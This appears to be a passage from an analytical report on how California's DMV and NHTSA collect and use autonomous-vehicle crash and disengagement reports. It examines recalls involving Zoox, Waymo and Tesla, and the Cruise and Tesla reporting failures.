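SFMTA nevertheless found ways that companies could undercount under the December 2025 draft. The draft referred to an "active travel lane", which left companies to decide when a lane was active. A car waiting for advice from a remote assistant might not count as unable to continue, even if it waited for half an hour. Companies would also judge for themselves whether they had interfered with an emergency. San Francisco's firefighters had recently dealt with cars that came too close to an emergency scene and then could not move. The companies said this was because the responders were too close to the cars.

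SFMTA suggested that the DMV use emergency services' information to check whether the companies' reports were complete. That would be a considerable improvement on disengagement reports, because a test driver's takeover usually leaves no record outside the company. A low count of immobilizations would still not be enough to show that the cars were safe, because a driverless car can also avoid immobilization by driving on when it should stop.

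### Hard braking

Hard-braking events are identified from measured speed and deceleration, so neither the test driver nor the company has to judge what would have happened otherwise. In 2025 the California DMV cited studies linking hard braking to traffic conflicts, including a 2021 analysis that found a threshold of 0.47 g (about 4.6 m/s²) best identified problem drivers. However, those studies concerned human drivers, and an automated system may brake hard for different reasons.

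The DMV's original threshold was a deceleration of more than 0.5 g with a loss of 7 miles per hour in one second. The final rule changed this threshold only slightly. More importantly, it counts only braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco has virtually no such roads apart from freeways, although more automated driving had taken place there than anywhere else in California. It expected companies to report no braking events in the city. Route choice could therefore distort this measure even more than it distorted disengagement rates, because a company that tests only on San Francisco's streets could have a perfect braking record by definition.

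The DMV reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision at higher speeds, and that counting every sharp stop would include sensible manoeuvres and mislead the public. This makes sense for rear-end crashes, but less so for pedestrians and cyclists, who are mostly on slower streets and, according to SFMTA, face up to a 25% risk of death when a vehicle hits them at less than 35 miles per hour. SFMTA asked the DMV to at least include any braking that involved a possible conflict with pedestrians or cyclists.

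SFMTA also accepted that a hard stop can be a sign of excellent or reckless driving. The DMV had planned to require a full description of what caused each event and what the company did about it, which would have helped to tell the two apart. It dropped the requirement because companies would have had to review the events by hand. The reports still identify the type of object that made the car brake, and the DMV can ask for more information about a particular event.

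The gaps in the new measures can also combine, so the new reports might omit a near miss that the old definition clearly covered. If a test driver takes over and brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian, the braking report excludes the event because it covers only braking in autonomous mode. The event isn't a system failure if nothing malfunctioned, and there is no collision to report if the car misses the pedestrian.

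### Miles and safety cases

Monthly mileage reports give the DMV a denominator for all these counts. SFMTA had asked for mileage by county and large city, to allow comparisons of driving in similar conditions, but the DMV required only totals for each type of permit. Companies must report the location of each system failure to four decimal places of latitude and longitude, which is accurate to about 11 metres, but don't have to report how many miles they drove in that city. An analyst could therefore map the failures in San Francisco but could not calculate the city's failure rate per mile.

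In the safety case, the company must explain why its system is safe rather than count events. The safety case must address at least 14 areas, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The blog contrasts it with the voluntary safety assessments that federal regulators have encouraged for nearly a decade, in which manufacturers have tended to describe their products only at a high level. California's safety case is compulsory, and the DMV can bring in outside experts to review it.

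A company can't improve a safety case just by reclassifying events, and it can use the safety case to explain the routes and driver instructions that a rate leaves out. But the company also chooses much of the argument. The Teamsters union called the safety case requirement vague and easy to manipulate. It wanted the California DMV to impose an existing technical standard, numerical safety targets and independent audits. The DMV declined, saying that no single standard covers automated driving and that companies should be free to explain the methods they used. It also dropped a proposal that companies submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of a material change.

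SFMTA wanted more evidence of performance on the road. It was confident that every applicant would say it had designed its cars to interact safely with emergency services, but San Francisco's motorcycle police and traffic officers frequently reported that self-driving cars pulled around them when they tried to close a lane.

The 2026 rules are still an improvement in several ways. The DMV gets information monthly instead of yearly, in standard formats, and can compare several measures that are unlikely to err in the same direction. It kept monthly reports during testing although the Alliance wanted quarterly ones, and kept the new measures although TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that they might not produce meaningful safety insights either. But for tests with a driver, where disengagement reports were mainly used, the new rules leave the company at least as much freedom as before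 to decide what counts.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A measure of safety should predict harm. The DMV has years of disengagement and collision reports from the same companies, so a researcher could test whether a company's disengagement rate in one year predicted its crashes per mile in the next. The test would have to account for the difference between city streets and freeways, and it would need many more crashes than a small company has. If the rate still didn't predict crashes, the DMV was right to abandon it. Once companies have filed enough monthly reports, researchers could test hard braking and system failures the same way, and mileage by city would make that test much more reliable.

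A separate test would show whether companies count consistently. Reviewers from outside the industry could take a random sample of takeovers from several companies' driving logs, decide which ones the rules cover, and compare their decisions with what the companies reported. The sample would have to include takeovers the companies didn't report. The DMV can ask for sensor data and video about particular incidents, but the 2026 rules don't require companies to hand over a log of every time a test driver took control.

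## Whether crash reports lead to investigations and recalls

A few crash reports may be enough for a regulator to start an inquiry, even if they don't measure how safe a company's cars are overall. NHTSA uses the reports filed under its Standing General Order this way. When the agency opens an investigation, it publishes a short document stating why, so outsiders can often tell whether those reports played a part. These documents support NHTSA's claim that the reports lead to investigations, but the evidence that they lead to recalls is weaker.

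### How the order has changed since 2021

NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). An amendment that August moved reporting to an online portal without substantially changing the requirements. Companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update on the tenth day. Serious crashes included any in which a vehicle was towed away. Companies objected because they sometimes tow test cars for reasons unrelated to the severity of the crash.

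In 2023 NHTSA gave companies five days to report a crash that led only to an air bag deployment or a tow. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, call this the most significant change for developers of automated driving systems, which had wanted it from early on. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) also clarified that a system counts as engaged if someone tried to switch it on within the 30 seconds before a crash, even if it did not turn on.

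The current version, in force since June 2025, gives companies more time for the worst crashes and drops some of the others.

| Event | 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user involved | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days, if a vehicle struck that person |
| Air bag deployment only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Towed vehicle only, ADS | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
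| Towed vehicle only, Level 2 | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| Other ADS crash | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, except some minor crashes |

The exception for minor ADS crashes applies if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000 and another vehicle ran into the automated car. NHTSA wanted to filter out the many crashes in which someone hits a stationary robotaxi. It also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

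Every revision of the order has kept the 30-second rule. A car at 65 miles per hour covers more than half a mile in that time, so some reports concern crashes in which the driver had been in control for a while. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation proposed a five-second limit, taken from European rules, which would cover only about the last 480 feet at that speed. NHTSA kept 30 seconds to allow for the handover between car and driver, and said a significant change might make it hard to compare trends with those under earlier versions of the order. A report therefore establishes only that the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and NHTSA has to find out whether the system contributed.

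### What NHTSA learned from running the order

NHTSA ended one-day reports partly because companies habitually call it about particularly noteworthy crashes. The order probably adds the least information about those crashes, because NHTSA would hear about them from the company or the news. It adds more about crashes too minor to prompt a call, which can matter a great deal if several of them follow the same pattern. Companies may call partly because of the order, though, since a company that has to file a report within days loses little by phoning first.

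The one-day deadline also required companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, and several told NHTSA that rushed reports were more likely to contain mistakes. The duplicate reports that confused NHTSA's staff could arise when a developer and a fleet operator both reported the same test-car crash. The agency kept a five-day deadline because evidence can disappear. It wants the less serious ADS reports monthly instead of quarterly because companies can change their software remotely at any time.

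NHTSA estimates that complying with the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down 39% from 31,319 under the previous version. It attributes 5,639 of the hours saved to categories of work that it abolished. Some of the remaining reduction comes from better estimates and more practised staff rather than from the new rules. The figures still leave out the reviewing work that the Alliance complained about.

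NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It assumes that an analyst can review three quarters of them in 15 minutes each and will need about two hours for each of the other 2,400 or so. The total is 6,582 hours a year, roughly the work of three or four full-time analysts. Most reports lead to no publicly visible action, which is normal for a screening system.

NHTSA sometimes follows up on crash reports without opening a formal inquiry. On March 3, 2026, it asked Tesla for data on eight crashes reported under the order. Tesla answered within a week but, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), asked the agency to withhold the material it had marked as confidential, including details of its software and how it investigates crashes. Outsiders can therefore see that the reports led NHTSA to ask questions, but not what it learned.

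A formal NHTSA inquiry usually begins as a preliminary evaluation, which the agency can upgrade to an engineering analysis if its concerns remain. If the inquiry leads to a robotaxi recall, the remedy is often a software update that the company installs on its own cars.

### Pony.ai and Autopilot

Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, recalled three cars in March 2022, the first recall of an automated driving system. One of its driverless test cars had hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, California, in October 2021. The federal crash-reporting order was already in force, but companies also had to report collisions to California's DMV, which suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit that November. NHTSA could have learned of the crash from several sources, so the recall doesn't show that the order was necessary.

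Walters and Watkins wrote in April 2023 that NHTSA had used data from the order to encourage "several voluntary recalls" of automated driving equipment, but did not name the companies. They also described a continuing dispute over whether recall rules apply to prototypes that manufacturers are still testing. A company may well agree to a voluntary recall partly to avoid that dispute, since it can easily update a handful of test cars.

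The order contributed less to the best-known recall of the period, in which Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on driver attention in Autopilot, its Level 2 driver assistance system. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes at emergency scenes that went back to 2018. The order was then only weeks old, so it could not have revealed the pattern, but it may have added evidence later. In a summary of Level 2 crashes, NHTSA wrote that reports under the order had led it to seek more data from several manufacturers, and that this information had helped an ongoing inquiry into a driver assistance system it did not name, probably Autopilot. Even so, NHTSA might well have obtained the recall without the order.

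### Tesla in poor visibility

The reports played a much clearer part in NHTSA's inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that still requires a driver to supervise. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives "Standing General Order (SGO) Incident Reports" as the reason for opening the inquiry. In four reported crashes, a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million cars.

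When NHTSA opened the inquiry, it listed no consumer complaints or early-warning reports about the problem. This is strong evidence against the Alliance's argument that the agency could drop Level 2 reporting and rely on those two sources, which, at least in this case, would have given it no reports of the problem.

By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, seven reported under the order and two by the manufacturer. There were still no consumer complaints or early-warning reports. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver too late to help. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

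Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day, nearly four months before NHTSA opened its inquiry, Tesla began developing an update to the detection system. Preparing the report may have made Tesla's engineers examine the crash properly, or Tesla may have finished its own review before filing the report and starting the update. The timing suggests that a reporting duty can affect a company before the regulator acts, although one case can't establish this.

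Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. After 17 months the agency had not obtained a recall, and it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA (2026) plans to examine whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond. The order gave the agency a lead it would otherwise have lacked, but by then it had not produced a remedy NHTSA could verify.

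### Zoox

The most complete example of a report leading to an inquiry and then a recall is the case of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In two crashes, a Toyota Highlander fitted with Zoox's automated system braked suddenly and a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Both motorcyclists had minor injuries. NHTSA received both reports under the order and confirmed that the cars had been driving themselves.

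Zoox's chronology shows how quickly a crash report can lead to an investigation. In the second crash, a motorcycle approached fast from behind and moved across the lane, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. Zoox reported the crash on April 29, 2024, and put a temporary fix in place the same day. It offered to discuss the crash with NHTSA and did so on May 1. The agency opened its inquiry on May 10, and Zoox had fully answered its questions by July 12.

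Zoox released a permanent software fix to all affected cars by November 7, 2024, and later recorded it as a recall. NHTSA closed the inquiry in March 2025 because of the recall and data showing that the update had fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) lists no consumer complaints, so nothing indicates that the agency would have noticed the pattern without the order.

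Zoox might have fixed the software anyway, since it acted before NHTSA opened the inquiry. But the inquiry required it to answer detailed questions and show that the fix worked, which the crash alone would not have done.

The 2025 changes could make a similar pattern harder to find. A robotaxi that brakes for no good reason will often be hit by another vehicle, such as a motorcycle. If nobody goes to hospital and the damage is below $1,000, the company might not have to report the crash, because the robotaxi did not strike anything. NHTSA says that reports of minor collisions are less likely to help it. That may be true of most of them, but some could help reveal a pattern of unnecessary braking.

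### Waymo

Three days after the Zoox inquiry began, NHTSA opened one into Waymo. Its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) attributes the inquiry to "Incident reports", without naming the order. The inquiry covered 22 incidents in which Waymo's cars had crashed without involving another road user or may have broken traffic laws. Only 17 were crashes, and the other five could not have been reportable under the order, so NHTSA must have had another source for at least some of its information. NHTSA soon added more incidents, according to its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024).

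None of the 22 incidents caused an injury, so the inquiry depended on a pattern of minor events. The order should be most useful in such cases. Single-vehicle crashes of this kind must still be reported however small the damage, because NHTSA kept that requirement when it introduced the $1,000 threshold.

Waymo recalled its software twice in the following year for similar problems. *NHTSA Campaign 24E049000*, a copy of the federal recall record, describes a June 2024 recall of 672 vehicles that could hit a pole. The second recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles that might hit roadway barriers, according to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025). The inquiry probably contributed to both recalls, since it was already examining collisions that involved no other vehicle.

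But Waymo had also recalled software in February 2024, before this inquiry began. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about a safety defect whether or not anyone has filed a crash report. Waymo finished updating the 672 cars in the pole recall on June 6, four days before the date on the recall record. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of what the order achieves, because it includes defects that the company would have found, fixed and reported without it.

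### How many inquiries drew on the reports

NHTSA hasn't said how many investigations drew on crash reports, but its published documents allow a partial count. Leaving Cruise aside, the table lists eight inquiries into automated vehicles that NHTSA opened between 2023 and 2026, but the list isn't complete.

| Inquiry | Opened | What prompted it | Did order reports help start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
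| Zoox, vehicle certification | March 2023 | Public material and Zoox's answers | No |
| Zoox, sudden braking | May 2024 | Two order reports | Yes |
| Waymo, unexpected driving | May 2024 | 22 incident reports | Probably |
| Tesla, poor visibility | October 2024 | Four order reports | Yes |
| Tesla, traffic violations | October 2025 | Complaints, order reports and media | Partly |
| Waymo, school buses | October 2025 | Media reports | No |
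| Tesla, Cybercab certification | September 2026 | Public information | No |
| Tesla, school zones | October 2026 | Petition with videos | No |

The two certification inquiries concern whether a vehicle's design meets federal standards, so crash reports were unlikely to prompt them. Of the six inquiries into how cars drove, NHTSA opened two because of reports filed under the order, and the reports contributed to a third and probably to a fourth. This is a good record for a system that takes only a few NHTSA analysts' time.

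NHTSA's inquiry *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers nearly 2.9 million Teslas and is based on consumer complaints, order reports and media reports. These sources can complement each other. A driver whose car runs a red light can complain even if there is no crash, and order reports can then show whether the same behaviour has caused crashes.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

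Neither of the two remaining inquiries into driving was prompted by a crash. In the first, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel turned in front of a stopped school bus and drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed the bus's crossing arm near children who were getting off, then passed the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the reason for the inquiry. Waymo did not have to report the incident under the order because the car had not hit anyone or anything.

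Waymo filed a recall in December 2025, less than eight weeks after the inquiry opened. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a design meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, the car could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The design flaw could have affected many cars, and NHTSA learned of it because somebody noticed and the press reported it.

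The recall covered about 3,000 cars. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint that a car had driven on while a student was still in the road, and that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". A regulator can learn from crash reports that a fix like this one has failed only if the failure causes a crash.

The second inquiry concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner sent NHTSA links to three videos in September 2026. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes. The agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition, so the allegation remains unproved. Tesla could presumably check its own speed data quickly, but the order doesn't require it to report speeding.

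Interference with emergency services is another example. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said self-driving companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of it, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may cause serious harm without a collision. California's new reports on stuck cars cover some of these incidents, but the federal order does not.

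NHTSA chose not to collect reports of near misses because they would mean extra work for companies. That is reasonable for near misses in general, which are hard to define and could be very numerous. It is less convincing for a few specific events, such as passing a school bus with its stop arm out or blocking an emergency vehicle. Companies could recognise these events from their own cameras, and the events are serious enough to report even if nobody is hurt. Unless companies are required to report them, NHTSA has to depend on bystanders to film them.

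### Missing mileage and uneven data

The order works well for finding individual problems, but without mileage data, it is hard to tell whether they are becoming more common. Investigation and recall records give a rough idea of fleet size. NHTSA's 2024 inquiry covered an estimated 444 Waymo vehicles, and a May 2026 recall over flooded roads covered 3,791, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. If Waymo's crash reports had risen eightfold in those two years, its rate per car would have stayed about the same. This comparison is crude because each car might also have driven more miles or moved to faster roads.

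Researchers can still use the reports to study what kinds of crashes happen. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes in which an automated system had been engaged. Such a study can show, for example, what share of crashes happen during turns, but working out whether turning is especially risky also requires data on how often the cars turn.

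Manufacturers also differ in how much crash data they collect, which is a problem mostly for Level 2 cars. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. If one learns of 90 and the other of 20, the first will appear to have more than four times as many crashes. It will also attract more of NHTSA's attention, although the second may have the same defect.

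Tesla's cars are unusually well connected, which could partly explain why the company appears so often in NHTSA's Level 2 investigations. But in the visibility inquiry, Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

The order also doesn't require a company to look for more information after its first report, so the company can remain fairly ignorant about the crash. Some companies have wrongly reported a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the reverse. NHTSA can correct these errors when it investigates a crash, but it might overlook a pattern if the first reports are too vague.

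### Evidence that would show what the order adds

NHTSA could answer much of this question from its own files. For every crash in an inquiry, it could publish when and how it first heard of the crash, alongside the date of the report under the order. This would show whether the reports usually alert the agency to problems or mainly add details to what it already knew from a phone call or news story. The agency could also publish how many reports each year lead to a request for data, an inquiry or a recall. A good time to start would be when it turns the order into a permanent regulation, as it plans to do.

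When NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025, it stopped requiring reports of some crashes, such as Level 2 crashes in which a tow was the only reporting trigger. Another test would be to count how many older reports of such crashes the agency used in an investigation. If the number is close to zero, the agency lost little by narrowing the order.

Researchers would find it harder to establish whether the reports cause recalls. Zoox put its temporary fix in place on the day it filed its report, and Tesla began work the day after filing its own, both before NHTSA had opened an inquiry. Researchers would need to compare how companies respond to crashes just above and just below the reporting threshold. If companies fix the software more quickly when they have to file a report, the duty to report is changing what they do; if not, the crash itself is probably prompting the fix.

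## Whether regulators catch incomplete, late or withheld reports

A crash report can alert NHTSA only if the company files it on time and includes the relevant facts. The agency doesn't verify every report, so it relies on follow-up questions and outside sources to find gaps. Four well-documented failures, involving Cruise, Tesla and Ford, show how these gaps are discovered and how long that can take.

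### What Cruise's staff knew

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what its staff had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), draws on more than 205,000 documents and on interviews with 88 current and former staff.

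The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, and its senior staff spent much of the night trying to correct the story. The video did not show the car dragging the pedestrian, but a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and the pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had moved one or two car lengths with the pedestrian beneath it. He posted this in a channel with 77 employees.

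The dragging came up at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. By then staff also had the full 45-second video from nine cameras. The leaders decided not to correct Cruise's public statement. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's communications staff were still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian. The video they showed reporters ended at the impact.

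### Briefings that relied on a video

Cruise contacted its regulators within hours and offered to brief them. Its staff planned to play the full video and answer questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself".

Before its briefing, NHTSA had asked how the car behaved after the impact, and whether the system or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped. In a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes, and the team prepared an answer in case NHTSA raised it. During the briefing, the video kept freezing because of the engineer's home internet connection. At least two people recalled that he also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. NHTSA's staff hadn't seen the car move after the impact and didn't ask about it, and nobody from Cruise told them.

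The DMV's briefing an hour later is harder to reconstruct. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remember the full version playing, with interruptions. A forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but called the dispute "beside the point" because Cruise never told the DMV about the dragging. Even Cruise's chief legal officer said he left the meeting unaware that the dragging had happened.

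The CPUC received only a phone call, in which Cruise's employee did not mention the dragging. The employee says he offered to show the video, but the CPUC analyst swore that the employee made no such offer. Some of Cruise's internal messages from before the dispute support the employee's account.

San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the full video that afternoon without technical problems. They noticed the second movement, asked to see it again and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, which Cruise confirmed. This was the only briefing that day in which officials discussed the dragging, even though Cruise's government affairs staff regarded the transport agency as a frequent adversary and had worried that it would leak the video.

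### The written reports

At 1:40 p.m. on October 3, Cruise sent NHTSA the full video of the crash. Less than an hour later, it filed the written report that the crash-reporting order then required within one day. The report was incomplete because it did not mention the dragging.

The paralegal who drafted the report did not know about the dragging. His draft went for approval to lawyers who had attended the NHTSA briefing. They and their colleagues changed the wording, for instance replacing "launching" the pedestrian with "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging to the report.

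In the order's instructions, NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", though some Cruise employees later argued that the order required them only to notify the agency of the collision. Cruise would have had a much better defence without the request for those details, since it had reported the crash on time and described the impact.

Cruise had to update the report after 10 days. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates. Forbes had published a local politician's account of the dragging four days earlier.

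In its 30-day report, filed on November 3, Cruise finally disclosed that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, had urged the company to include this, although one Cruise lawyer thought it unnecessary because the company was about to describe the dragging in a recall notice.

The DMV also received an incomplete written account, though not a formal report. On the morning of October 3, before the DMV's briefing, a senior Cruise executive emailed the agency's director a summary of the crash that did not mention the dragging. Cruise did not file the DMV's collision form, because it understood the form to cover only cars running under a testing permit, and this car was running under a deployment permit. California's 2026 rules require collision reports under both types of permit.

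### How the agencies found out

| Agency | What Cruise provided on October 3 | How the agency learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Full video, played without interruption | Officials saw it in the video and asked |
| NHTSA | Interrupted video, then the full file and an incomplete report | Staff watched the file |
| DMV | An incomplete email summary, then a video whose contents are disputed | Another government agency told it |
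| CPUC | A phone call | Cruise sent the full video on October 19 |

None of these agencies learned about the dragging from a mandatory written report. NHTSA learned of it from video it had requested, and the DMV learned of it because officials in different agencies talked to each other. On October 10 the DMV demanded footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer compilation that lacked the camera angles that showed the dragging most clearly. The DMV insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

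The inquiry NHTSA opened on October 16 covered far more than the one crash. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), the agency opened it after receiving two reports under the order and finding two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. It then reviewed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. An incomplete report can therefore still be useful if the agency is willing to demand the company's own records.

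### The consequences for Cruise

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, 22 days after the crash. The agency said it did so because the car's behaviour was unsafe and because Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement had made that behaviour harder for it to judge. Cruise soon paused driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled the software on 950 cars, with an update that would have kept the car still after the October crash.

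The financial penalties came later. In December the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. A judge refused Cruise's request for mediation and told the company to submit the settlement for approval, with Quinn Emanuel's report attached.

NHTSA penalized Cruise in September 2024, almost a year after the crash. Under a two-year consent order, Cruise would pay $1.5 million, submit a plan for better reporting and meet the agency every quarter (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a further $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement.

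The suspension was probably the most effective of these sanctions. It immediately stopped Cruise from carrying passengers in driverless cars in California, while the fines were small for a company owned by General Motors. By January 2025 Cruise had ceased business.

### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise admitted in the criminal case that it had provided a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation.

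Quinn Emanuel's best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video and answered the city officials' questions on the day after the crash. A company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have done either. But the law firm's report also includes one employee's recollection that a colleague said of the DMV meeting, "we dodged a bullet". The firm accepted that two senior employees may have been relieved, but did not think this proved a plan to deceive.

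Both conclusions can be true because they answer somewhat different questions. The law firm said that the evidence did not prove a plan to hide the dragging, which is weaker than saying there was no such plan. The criminal charge concerned the written record, and it covered an intent to influence the investigation as well as to obstruct it. Someone could leave the dragging out of a report so that NHTSA would concentrate on the Nissan driver, without expecting to keep the dragging secret for long.

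The two investigations also drew on different evidence. Quinn Emanuel had not interviewed any regulators and was still reviewing documents when it reported. Federal investigators had more time, and *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, credits Cruise with giving them information they could not otherwise have obtained. But Cruise made its admission as part of a negotiated agreement, so no court tested the evidence about who intended what.

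In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but describes none of General Motors'. Smith also thought the firm was too gentle about Cruise's dealings with the press. In his view, Cruise had clearly misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally.

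The criminal admission is the stronger evidence about the written report, since a company has little reason to confess to an intent that prosecutors could not plausibly show. The DMV, however, could suspend the permits because the omission had made its work harder. It did not have to prove why Cruise's staff kept quiet, so it could act much sooner than a regulator that had to prove deceit first.

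### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA found a different problem at Tesla by comparing the crash date and filing date on each report. According to NHTSA (2025), many of Tesla's reports concerned crashes that had happened "several months or more" before Tesla filed them. The rules then required companies to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others one by one. It blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

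NHTSA opened an audit in August 2025. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that September, lists 123 suspect reports. One of them is also among the seven order reports that led to the inquiry into Tesla's driving system in poor visibility, so at least one late report contained information that NHTSA needed.

The reporting deadline runs from the day a company receives notice of a crash, so a long gap between the crash and the report doesn't prove a violation. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla when it first had notice of each crash. It also asked for a history of system outages and an explanation of the vague sources Tesla had given, such as "Internal Data Process Review". If a car sent Tesla evidence of a crash but Tesla's software failed to flag it, NHTSA and Tesla could reasonably disagree about when Tesla had notice.

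NHTSA had to use other sources to find crashes that Tesla never reported, because comparing dates cannot reveal them. In its September letter, the agency mentioned allegations that Tesla had not reported some crashes it knew about from customers' claims, and demanded a list of any such crashes. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA dropped that demand and asked instead how Tesla handles claims that its own data don't support. It also asked Tesla to explain why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had learned about from a newspaper article.

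Tesla was still reprocessing older data, or had only recently finished, when NHTSA wrote to it. The agency asked Tesla to confirm by November 21, 2025, that no unreviewed data remained. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome since, so it is unclear whether Tesla broke the rules, whether its explanation was true, or how many crashes were still missing.

NHTSA could also have noticed the delays sooner. The audit began 14 months after Tesla filed its late report of the fatal crash in the visibility inquiry. A computer could flag a late report on the day it arrives, and an official would then only need to ask when the company had received notice.

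### Tesla's redacted robotaxi crashes

In the second Tesla case, the company withheld all its robotaxi crash narratives from the public until May 2026. NHTSA had the full text throughout, because a company that claims confidentiality must still give the agency an unredacted version. Every other operator of automated cars had published its narratives, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

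The 17 crashes happened in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026. In six of them, Tesla's car was stationary when another road user hit it. In at least five others, the car hit or clipped something stationary while the automated system was driving, such as a metal chain, an electrical pole or a parked tow truck.

Two of the narratives made a bigger difference, because they showed that a remote operator had been driving in what had looked, in the public data, like crashes of the automated system. In both cases, the safety monitor in the car had asked for help and the operator had taken over. The first operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. The second drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

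Remote driving raises different safety questions, such as whether the operator can see enough and the connection is fast enough. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote staff at other companies typically advise the driving software instead of steering the car. Unlike outside researchers, NHTSA could have examined these questions from the start.

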